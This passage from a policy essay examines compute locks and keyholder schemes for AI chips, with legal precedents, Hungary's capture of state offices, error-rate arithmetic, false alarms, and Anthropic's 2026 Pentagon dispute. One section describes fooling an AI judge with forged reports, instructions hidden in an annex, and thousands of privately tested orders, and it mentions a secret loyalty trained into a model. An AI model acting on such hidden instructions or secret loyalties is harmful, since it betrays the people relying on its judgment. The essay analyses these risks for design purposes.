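Both courts searched the whole arrangement for any power the person had kept. In a compute scheme, that power might be the right to appoint replacement keyholders, which resembles Lawrence's power to appoint trustees. It might also be a vote on updates to the chips' rules, or the authority to certify whether a preset condition has been met. Someone with that authority is in much the same position as the Andersons were as protectors.

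A dead-man mechanism would give very little legal protection to keyholders who are free and reachable, because a judge could order them to sign the next compute licence.

Under a 5-of-9 rule, no keyholder can release the compute alone, but each can add a signature. A court would probably expect a keyholder to sign and to seriously try to persuade the others to do the same. If five keyholders had destroyed their keys, the remaining four could sign and truthfully say that they could do nothing more. The five would have to explain when and why they had destroyed their keys. Destroying a key after a court had ordered a release would risk a charge of criminal contempt or obstruction of justice for making compliance impossible.

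Keyholders abroad are the closest parallel to AsiaCiti. American judges could do little to compel them, and might suspect that the people at home chose them for that reason. An international agreement that gave each country a key would look more respectable than a private contract signed shortly before an election.

The choice of trigger also matters. The Cook Islands clause activated because a court had issued an order, and the judges understandably saw it as an attack on their authority. A chip that stays locked until parliament has voted doesn't single out courts, although it may block the same order.

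### Orders to build a new power

A government may also order someone to create a power they lack. The FBI tried this with Apple in 2016. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, investigators had a locked iPhone that might erase its contents after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software without that protection, so that the FBI could try every combination.

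Apple couldn't read the phone's contents, but it had the signing key that iPhones require before they accept new software. It estimated that writing the requested software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Because it could comply, Apple argued that the court had no authority to demand the software and that writing it would endanger other customers. The day before the hearing, the FBI said it might have another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the question.

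In a parallel case in New York, Apple could have complied, because the phone ran older software that the company could still bypass. The magistrate judge refused the government's request anyway. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a law that fills gaps in court procedure. The judge concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Apple's ability to comply therefore did not by itself oblige it to do so.

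A chip manufacturer would be in a similar position if it could bypass the keyholders by signing new firmware. A judge would then have to decide how much work the government may demand and under which law. The manufacturer's claim of impossibility would be much stronger if the chip's designers had wired the check permanently into the circuit, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, because new firmware would not remove it.

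Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 comes closer to giving the government this authority. It lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a communications company to maintain the ability to remove encryption that it has applied. The *Washington Post* reported that the government served one on Apple in early 2025. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups with keys that only the customer has. Apple did not build a way in, and in February 2025 it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Their backups stayed under ordinary encryption, so Apple has the keys to those backups and can answer a warrant for them.

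The US director of national intelligence said in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October the press was reporting a second notice, limited to British users. At the start of 2026 the setting was still unavailable to new British customers, and a tribunal hearing on Apple's challenge had been planned for early that year. The law restricts what companies may reveal about these notices, so the public has learned about much of the dispute from leaks and changes to the product.

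The British notices show that a government can overcome an excuse of inability without proving it false, by forbidding a company to offer products that leave the company unable to comply. A legislature could similarly forbid compute locks that prevent compliance, at least on chips not yet made. It could ban the use of existing chips with hardwired locks or order their replacement, but the law would not unlock them.

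### What the Defense Production Act can compel

An American government that wanted compute quickly would probably use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its best-established power is to make suppliers fill certain government orders before anyone else's. The president can also require companies to accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Rozenshtein describes these broader powers as largely untested. Presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

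The regulations call a government order with priority a "rated order", which is rated either DO or the more urgent DX. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (15 CFR 700.13, 2019), a supplier must normally accept every rated order and may not charge more or impose worse terms than it does for comparable customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) made only formatting changes to this section.

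A supplier must reject a rated order that it can't fill by the requested date, and offer to accept it for the earliest date it could deliver. It can't use work for lower-priority customers as an excuse. If a 14-day time lock held back the compute, the operator would have to reject an order for delivery tomorrow and offer delivery in two weeks. If nobody could ever supply the key, the operator would have no date to offer.

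In other cases the supplier may reject the order but doesn't have to. These include orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", and orders from buyers who won't meet the supplier's regular terms. A company may also reject orders for things it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. An AI company that had used a cluster only for its own research might rely on this exception. If it had rented out part of the cluster, it would have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had rented out.

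All these grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department can withdraw them. But it couldn't make an operator produce a signature the operator doesn't have. The Act's criminal penalties, up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, are for people who wilfully fail to do what it requires, so an operator who really can't comply may have a defence.

It is less clear whether the government could send a rated order to the keyholders themselves. A company that signs compute licences for a fee is performing a service and would struggle to deny it. A keyholder that had never approved military work, under a rule published years earlier, could argue that approving such work was not a service it performed. The time limits would make deliberation difficult. Suppliers normally have 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 for a DX order, but in an emergency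 the government can demand an answer within six hours.

The hardest disputes concern whether an order is for an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein examined this after the defence secretary threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic. If the government wants the same AI model without the contract's restrictions on its use, it can argue that only the terms have changed, and the Act's broad wording on allocation supports this argument. Retraining the model looks more like making a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act covers products that a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to say so clearly.

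The same distinction applies to compute. Ordering an operator to run a new customer's work on a cluster that is already unlocked is close to the Act's ordinary use, while ordering a manufacturer to design firmware that bypasses nine keyholders is closer to the demand on Apple. Even then, Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case than the FBI had, because this Act expressly grants a power to compel. A company that objected would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Getting one can take days, so if complying meant releasing the compute, the ruling might come too late. A lock that the company couldn't open would keep the compute out of use while the judge decided.

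Most of the Act's powers are temporary and were due to end on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted an extension to 11 December as part of a stopgap funding bill, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that the stopgap had become law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a separate bill would extend the powers by five years and add conditions on when the president may use the priority and allocation powers.

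### A system nobody controls, and the people who built it

Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling deposits from many users, so outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change the main pools. Two years later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the service, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

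In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The law allowed sanctions on "property", and the court held that smart contracts nobody can change aren't property. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025.

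This is probably the best American precedent for treating a system as beyond anyone's control. But the judges were interpreting one word in a sanctions law, and the programs ran on thousands of computers around the world. A compute cluster is a building full of chips with a clear owner, so the government could seize it even if the chips would not run.

The ruling did not protect the developers either. Prosecutors had charged one of them, Roman Storm, with helping to launder more than $1 billion. They looked beyond the unchangeable programs to the parts of the service the developers still ran, such as the website most customers used. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobbying group that supports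 him.

The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a new trial on the other two charges, which carry a maximum of 40 years in prison, will begin on 26 April 2027. In late August 2026 the judge had not yet decided Storm's request for an acquittal, filed almost a year earlier. His lawyers point to a recent Supreme Court decision that an internet provider was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its service.

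People who design a compute lock would face different accusations, since withholding compute isn't money laundering. But even if a company had given up the key and couldn't open the lock, prosecutors could still question it about everything it continued to do, such as supplying the firmware, choosing the keyholders and running the licence server.

### Which forms of inability are most likely to succeed

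The strongest claim of inability would come from a keyholder who never had the power to release the compute. Suppose a manufacturer, to satisfy an export agreement, designs its chips with a hardwired limit that no key can lift. Years later, a bank buys some of the chips and then becomes a keyholder. If a president orders the bank to lift the limit, the bank has not given up any power to comply, and it has no hidden role to resign from. It can prove its inability by producing the chip's published design.

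Giving up control early helps mainly because it makes it harder to argue that someone was trying to escape a particular order. The Andersons' trust predated the fraud, but they still went to jail because they could reverse its refusal. An independent purpose, such as protecting chips from thieves, gives a judge an innocent explanation for why a keyholder cannot comply, but it would not excuse one who still had a spare key.

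Destroying a key is an intermediate case. A keyholder who destroys it on a schedule published long before any dispute can show that nobody was reacting to a particular government. If the keyholder destroys it after reading news of an order, the act looks much more like that of Lawrence, who moved his money shortly before an award he expected to lose. A time lock is easier to defend than either kind of destruction because it only postpones compliance, but the keyholder must be ready to obey when the lock expires.

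Congress could also authorise the inability by creating the scheme in a statute that bars keyholders from holding a key for certain uses. A keyholder without such a key would then be following the law, so a judge would have little reason to call the inability self-created, and the government would have to ask Congress to change the statute. A leader with a compliant legislature could get the statute repealed, which would end the protection.

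## When would a preset trigger refuse wrongly or fail to refuse?

Even a lock that no court can open is useful only if it refuses the right orders. With a preset condition, wrongful releases are probably harder to prevent than wrongful refusals, because the people behind an illegitimate order can study the condition and prepare for it.

### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because legislators set the maximum speed in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards whether 100 was reasonable in fog. A preset condition is a rule about which orders may unlock the chips, while keyholders with discretion apply a standard, such as "refuse orders that serve a power grab".

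Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more effort to create, since someone has to think through the possible cases beforehand, while standards take more effort to apply, since people have to decide what they mean each time. A rule is therefore worth the effort when many similar cases will come up. A chip's location check might run millions of times and always test the same thing. An order to hand a country's largest cluster to a new agency might come once in a decade, and the next one would probably look quite different.

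Kaplow argues that people are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. That favours rules. But seeing in advance which orders the chips will accept would help dishonest officials as much as honest ones.

A simple rule such as "No release during a declared emergency" would block flood forecasting during a flood, and it would miss a leader who seizes power without declaring an emergency. The designers could add exceptions and extra conditions. The result would still be a rule, because Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from whether its content is settled before or after people act. Each exception would prevent some wrongful refusals, but would also give a government another way to qualify for release.

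The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that adding detail to a rule can never remove all doubt about when it applies. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle or a child's toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so someone has to decide the doubtful cases when they arise.

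A chip that accepts a release order only with a signed record of a two-thirds vote can check the signature and the numbers in the record. It can't judge whether the vote was valid if police kept part of the opposition out of the building. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself, with well over the two-thirds majority it needed. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. A clerk could have signed an accurate record of that vote, and a chip with this rule would have accepted the release order.

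### A checklist for the Frankenstate

Hart's problem concerns single facts that don't fit a rule. A government can also do harm while clearly satisfying every rule. In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, Scheppele (2013) calls such a government a "Frankenstate" because its leader assembles it from parts that each exist in some respectable democracy. The harm comes from combining parts that are unobjectionable on their own. Someone who inspects the country "with a checklist" will find elections, a parliament and courts, and will tick every box.

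Scheppele gives Hungary as an example. While Viktor Orbán was in opposition, between 2002 and 2010, his party hired private law firms to draft a plan for taking control of the state. It divided the plan into small pieces and gave each to a different firm, so the lawyers may not have understood what they were helping to build. After the 2010 election, parliament passed a new constitution and more than 400 laws in under three years. A chip that checks one order against one condition would have even less information than those lawyers, so it could also fail to detect the larger plan.

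Parliament let the governing party choose constitutional judges without anyone else's votes, raised their number from 11 to 15, and then limited the court's power to review laws. A separate reform, which the party presented as a way to clear backlogs, let two officials send any case to any court. Many countries have larger courts or move cases around, but together these reforms gave the party control over every politically sensitive case. If a compute lock required a court ruling, such a government could arrange a friendly lawsuit and choose the judge.

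Hungary also copied foreign rules without the features that limited their harm. Scheppele explains in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* that German law lets the size of electoral districts vary by up to 25 per cent. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommends no more than 10 per cent. The variation does little harm in Germany because parties fill half the seats from lists, and the method of sharing out those seats restores the overall balance. Orbán's government adopted the same 25 per cent limit but combined it with an Italian method of giving extra seats to the winner. Critics of the districts had to explain why Germany could allow this variation and Hungary couldn't. A preset condition that accepted any election rule used by an established democracy would have accepted Hungary's 25 per cent limit.

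Designers could respond by making the chips lock only after a combination of changes, such as a government replacing most of the top court, shortening the terms of independent officials and changing the constitution without opposition votes, all within two years. That test would have locked the chips fairly early under Orbán, but it might also have locked them under the people who replaced him.

Orbán lost the 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose party won enough seats to amend the constitution. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele described an amendment that would remove the president, change the membership of the constitutional court and cut short the terms of several senior officials. Critics attacked it for not following legal procedures. Scheppele supported it anyway, because Orbán had written those procedures to keep his own people in office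 and because Magyar was also limiting his own power. An earlier amendment limits any prime minister to a total of eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning and leaves Magyar at most one more term.

Human Rights Watch and other rule-of-law organisations disagree with her. The dispute is about motives and probable effects, and both sides accept most of the facts a chip could check. Keyholders would have some chance of telling the two governments apart, but they would also bring their own politics to the question, which is the main argument for not asking them.

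### Capturing whoever certifies the facts

A government that can't meet a condition may be able to take over the office whose key signs the trigger input. In Hungary, Scheppele reports, the governing party filled the audit office, the election commission, the public prosecutor's office, the media board and several other supervisory bodies with its own supporters. It presented these changes as strengthening the offices, and gave the new officials longer terms. Under a compute lock, each new head would have inherited the office's signing key, so the government could have obtained valid signatures without stealing a key.

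Scheppele told Gultasli that Orbán controlled all the important parts of government within three years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips take about as long to drop out of frontier use. A chip could therefore enter use while its certifiers were independent and still be in use after a single party had gained control of them.

Requiring several certifiers makes capture harder, but it also gives each of them a veto. Suppose a lock needs signatures from three offices, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being controlled by people who would abuse it. If the offices are independent, the chance that all three would approve an illegitimate order is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The chance that at least one would block a legitimate order is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. A rule that accepts any two of the three brings both figures to about 10 per cent. Real offices are not independent, since the same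 majority often appoints all of them, so the risk of a wrongful release is higher than these figures.

Captured certifiers are most likely to cause wrongful refusals after their side has lost power. When Magyar took office, Hungary's president was an Orbán ally with three years left in office, and no law could take effect without the president's signature. The year before, parliament had removed the one practical way to impeach a president. A lock that required the president's signature would have kept compute from a government with an overwhelming majority, and might have released it to the government voters had just rejected.

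A missing deadline can have the same effect. Orbán's government created a budget council of its own supporters that could veto any budget that added to the national debt. The law set no deadline for the veto, and another provision let the president dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March. In 2013 Scheppele warned that the council could wait until shortly before that date, veto the budget and bring down an opposition government in its first year. A compute lock would be open to similar abuse if it required an office's certificate by a fixed date but set the office no deadline for deciding.

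While in power, Poland's Law and Justice party unlawfully put judges onto the constitutional court. The next government couldn't easily remove them, so it stopped publishing the court's decisions, which can't take effect until they are published. Scheppele calls this neither elegant nor legal, though she thinks it kept the court from obstructing the recovery. A lock that waits for a published ruling would depend on the office that runs the official gazette as much as on the court.

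### An AI system as the judge

An AI system could apply a standard without leaving the decision to keyholders. It could read the order, the emergency statute, the attorney general's opinion and several years of new laws, then approve or refuse within minutes. If the chips acted directly on its answer, it would be an automatic trigger, but unlike a checklist, it could weigh a combination of facts. Nobody could pressure it by threatening its family or career, since it has neither. It could also look for a Frankenstate more thoroughly than nine busy keyholders, since a current model can easily read 400 statutes.

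Someone still has to run the model, choose the documents it sees and install updates, and an official could threaten or pressure any of these people. The model's developer might also have trained a secret loyalty into it, a danger that Forethought describes.

A government could also mislead the model. It could supply forged intelligence reports about an imminent attack, which the model would have few ways to check, or hide instructions to the model inside a long annex. If it had its own copy of the model, it could test 10,000 versions of an order in private and send only the version that the model approved. A lawyer trying to persuade nine keyholders gets only one serious attempt, and a failed attempt alerts them. Keeping the model secret would make private testing harder, but it would also prevent the public from examining the model. Replacing the nine keyholders with nine copies of the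 model would add very little protection, since a document that fools one copy will usually fool the rest.

Nobody is known to have tested an AI system in this role. The closest discussion is in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so can't be certain that its assessment of a situation is correct. This applies to compute orders too, though there would usually be more time to correct a mistake than with nuclear weapons. Past power grabs wouldn't make a very good test, because a model trained on accounts of Hungary, for example, would already have the outcome in its training data. Developers would have to invent new cases, and experts would disagree about the correct answers to the most important ones.

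An AI system may be more useful as an adviser. It could tell keyholders that an order resembles an earlier pattern and list the laws that led up to it. The keyholders could then check its reasons before acting.

### Why most refusals could be mistakes

Even an accurate trigger will be wrong most of the times it refuses if illegitimate orders are rare. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is illegitimate, and that a trigger refuses 95 per cent of illegitimate orders and 2 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse 95 of the 100 illegitimate ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. So 1,998 of its 2,093 refusals, or about 21 in every 22, would be wrong.

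This doesn't mean that the trigger is useless, because the two errors may have very different costs. Let q be the share of orders that are illegitimate, s the share of those that the trigger refuses, and f the share of legitimate orders that it refuses. Let L be the average cost of a wrongful release and R the average cost of a wrongful refusal. Compared with releasing compute on every order, the trigger saves q × s × L per order and costs (1 − q) × f × R. It is worth having if the saving is larger, which means that

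L / R > (1 − q) × f / (q × s).

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.999 × 0.02 / (0.001 × 0.95), or about 21. Automatic refusal is the better choice only if a wrongful release is more than 21 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The table gives the result for other assumptions. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates.

| Illegitimate orders | Share of them refused | Legitimate orders refused | Refusals that are wrong | L must exceed R by a factor of |
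|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 95% | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 68% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 2% | 99.5% | 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 98% | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.2% | 68% | 2.1 |

A factor of 21 is not very demanding when the alternatives are a permanent seizure of power and a week's delay to a research project. It is much harder to justify if the refused order was for air defence during an attack. Emergency orders are also more likely than routine ones to look unusual, so the legitimate orders a trigger refuses may be among the most urgent. A designer who estimated R from the average order would set it too low.

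The comparison also changes if keyholders would refuse some of the illegitimate orders anyway. Suppose they would refuse 80 per cent of illegitimate orders and only 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. Replacing them with the trigger stops an extra 15 per cent of illegitimate orders but refuses an extra 1.5 per cent of legitimate ones, and the required factor rises to about 100. If keyholders under threat would refuse only 30 per cent of illegitimate orders, the factor falls to about 23. The case for an automatic trigger therefore depends a good deal on how badly keyholders would perform under pressure.

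Designers could apply the trigger only to contested orders, of which perhaps 1 in 20 is illegitimate. If the error rates stayed the same, about 29 per cent of refusals would be wrong. But the trigger would probably refuse legitimate orders more often, because one that half the country disputes looks much more like a power grab than a routine one does. If it refused 20 per cent of legitimate contested orders, four out of five refusals would be wrong. The required factor would be 4, which is still much better than 21. However, someone would need a separate test to decide which orders count as contested.

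The formula leaves out deterrence. A leader who knows that the chips will refuse may never send the order, and that success isn't counted as a refusal. But s will fall below 95 per cent if governments learn to write orders that pass. The Frankenstate gives reason to expect that they would, and the fourth row of the table shows what happens if half of them succeed.

### What false triggers and rigid delays have cost

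*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a famous Cold War false alarm from an automatic system. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a missile-warning bunker near Moscow. Relations with the West were very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. According to RFE/RL, a satellite indicated during Petrov's shift that the United States had fired five ballistic missiles at the Soviet Union. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

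He judged the alarm to be false. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that a real American attack would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the country, so five made no sense. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Accounts differ on what he did next. The Arms Control Association reports that he refused to pass on the alert, while Chatham House says he reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. The alarm did no harm in the end. Chatham House thinks that if he had confirmed it, the high command might have issued a preliminary order that made the forces ready to launch, but a launch would still have needed a further decision.

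Petrov judged the alarm partly by how a sensible enemy would attack, which was not part of the warning system's calculation. A keyholder could similarly ask why an emergency order arrived at midnight on the last day of a president's term. But one officer's good judgement does not show that keyholders would generally judge well, since another officer might have confirmed the alarm. Designers could also have written part of Petrov's reasoning into a rule, such as "ignore the satellites unless the radar agrees". The stakes are also different for compute locks, because a false alarm in 1983 pushed people towards an irreversible attack, whereas a false trigger on a lock withholds compute that people can usually release later.

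Testing can set off a false alarm. The Arms Control Association describes an earlier American false alarm in which computers reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning system. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from calling to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. Engineers who test a compute lock with fake trigger inputs would need to keep their test keys out of the real chips.

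China's stock-market circuit breaker failed in a different way, because people changed their behaviour when they saw a halt coming. Under the rule, which took effect at the start of January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5 per cent, and for the day if it moved by 7 per cent. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that the index fell 7 per cent on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator withdrew the mechanism that evening, after four trading days. By then, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), shares had lost 12 per cent in Shanghai and 15 per cent in Shenzhen since the end of December.

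The breaker didn't cause all of that loss. The regulator's spokesman said it was not the main reason for the fall, but admitted that it had done more harm than good. Analysts told Reuters that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model the mechanism mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. As prices approach the threshold, they become much more volatile and so more likely to reach it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and disagree about how strong it was in China. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that exchanges could reduce the effect by halting trade when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level.

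The effect would not carry over exactly from a stock market with millions of traders to a cluster with one operator and perhaps a few thousand customers. But people who expected the chips to lock would still act early. If a rule locked the cluster 60 days after a declaration of emergency, a government would do its most important computing in the first 59 days. Ordinary customers would hurry to copy their models and data to other data centres, and the cluster might become less useful before the lock took effect.

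The Compound case shows that a fixed delay can prolong the risk of large losses even when everyone agrees on the remedy. Compound is a blockchain lending service that pays its users in a token called COMP. In late September 2021, a faulty update let some users claim far too many tokens. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said nobody could switch off the payments and any change needed a seven-day process. He put the worst possible loss at 280,000 tokens, about $80 million.

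Leshner later put the worst case higher, at 490,000 tokens at risk, worth about $150 million, according to CoinMarketCap. By 3 October users had taken 354,000 tokens, worth more than $110 million, and returned 117,000, leaving a net loss of about $74 million. The repair took effect on 8 October, according to Compound (2021), after a vote of 1,037,107 to 0.

Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound had adopted the delay to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the founding company out of the main decisions. Leshner denied that decentralisation was to blame. The delay had no exception for repairs because an attacker could describe almost any change as a repair. A 14-day time lock on compute would likewise force a wait, even if every party in parliament wanted the cluster for an urgent task on the first day.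 The comparison is imperfect because Compound was losing money every hour, while locking a cluster often only delays work.

The internet's root key is the closest of these examples to a quorum of keyholders. Computers use DNSSEC to check that website addresses are genuine, and the check depends on a single key at the top. Every three months, staff and outside representatives meet in a secure building, open two safes and use that key to sign the keys for a later quarter. On 11 February 2020, the day before one of these ceremonies, routine maintenance revealed a fault that kept staff out of one safe. IANA announced a delay and named a second complete facility in Virginia as a possible substitute (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). By the evening of 15 February, a repair team had opened the safe and was fitting a new lock, and the ceremony could go ahead that night (Davies, 2020).

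Nobody lost service, because the root key's managers renew early and the signatures already in use were valid until about the end of March. With daily signatures and no reserve, the jammed safe would have caused a failure lasting several days.

The managers had a harder problem two months later, when the coronavirus pandemic kept the outside representatives from travelling. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony the checks would start to fail in July. The managers decided to produce signatures for nine months instead of three. According to The Register (2020), they also replaced the outside representatives with their own staff. They had considered drilling open three deposit boxes to reach the representatives' cards.

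Those decisions were sensible for a key that protects website addresses. They would be worrying if the keyholders were guarding against a power grab, because an emergency had tripled the length of the authorisation and removed the outsiders from the room. A government could produce both results by inventing an emergency or closing the airports.

### Setting off the lock on purpose

All these failures were accidents. No automatic lock on frontier AI compute is in use, so there is no known case of anyone deliberately setting one off. But an attacker wouldn't be limited to the 2 per cent of legitimate orders that a trigger refuses by chance. A foreign state could wait until the country most needed the cluster and then cause the trigger to refuse a legitimate order.

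How an attacker would cause a wrongful refusal depends on the design. The attacker could block renewals to a dead-man mechanism, while a little drilling or heat might be enough to set off a tamper sensor. With a preset condition, the attacker has to produce or prevent a trigger input, which can be cheap. Suppose the chips lock while any court challenge to an order is pending, to give judges time. Then anyone who can pay a filing fee can shut down the cluster, and can file again when the first case ends. If the chips lock when the government declares an emergency, an enemy could stage an attack that forces it to declare one.

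False triggers could also make a power grab easier. China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker after two bad days. A president who wanted to get rid of a compute lock might deliberately cause several false triggers during real crises, and voters would then probably support removing it.

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a related objection to the AI Kill Switch Act. The bipartisan bill would force technology companies to build shut-off controls into their AI systems. The writers, a group of lawyers and technologists, argue that these controls would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and they prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Their argument is a prediction, and they give no example of an attack through a kill switch.

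Designers can partly answer this objection by applying those remedies to the lock. They can require two independent inputs to trigger it, just as radar provided a check on the satellite warnings Petrov received. They can also slow the cluster down before stopping it, so that a false trigger does less damage.

Testing would help most with wrongful refusals. For the first few years, the trigger could record whether it would have refused each order, without locking anything. To be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than 2 per cent of legitimate orders, the designers would need to see about 150 legitimate orders pass without a wrongful refusal, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is just under 5 per cent. At one order a week, that takes almost three years. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent would take about 1,500 orders, or 29 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

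Wrongful releases are harder to test for, because a healthy democracy produces almost no illegitimate orders to practise on. The designers could hire lawyers to act as an ambitious government and pay them for every abusive order that gets past the conditions. They would have to repeat the exercise whenever parliament changed the laws the conditions rely on.

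## What did Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 show?

Two disputes in 2026 give some direct evidence of how real officials would respond to a refusal, which lawyers hired to play an ambitious government can only guess. In February the Pentagon told the AI company Anthropic to lift its last restrictions on military use of Claude, its family of AI models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. In June the government restricted access to two new Anthropic models, and the company obeyed although it disagreed.

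These disputes are only loosely comparable to one over a compute lock. Anthropic decided alone, without a quorum, and both orders concerned AI models, not chips. No court found that anyone was attempting a power grab. But officials and judges had to decide how to treat a private body that could say no to the government, and they would face the same problem with keyholders.

### Two exclusions in a contract

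*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used a version made for national security customers. That version's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision.

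These exclusions were promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the terms. A keyholder who handed over the keys to a cluster, along with a written list of forbidden uses, would be in a similar position.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that legislators had written surveillance law before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon AI contract.

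Hegseth held that the law and the chain of command should limit the armed forces, and that no supplier should add limits of its own. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions, but the two disagreed about whether "lawful" was enough of a limit. Hungary showed that a legal test protects people only as well as the current law does.

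Anthropic's attempt to make its rule more flexible also counted against it. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, the company's leaders said at a meeting in December that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Someone has to grant an exception, and a commander in the middle of an operation would naturally see that person as holding a veto. Keyholders who kept the power to waive a preset condition in emergencies might face the same complaint.

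### Three days to answer

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

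Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two separate laws.

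The measures threatened far more than Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. Its main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. A government could put the same kind of pressure on a chip manufacturer or bank that served as a keyholder, by threatening its business with customers who had nothing to do with the compute.

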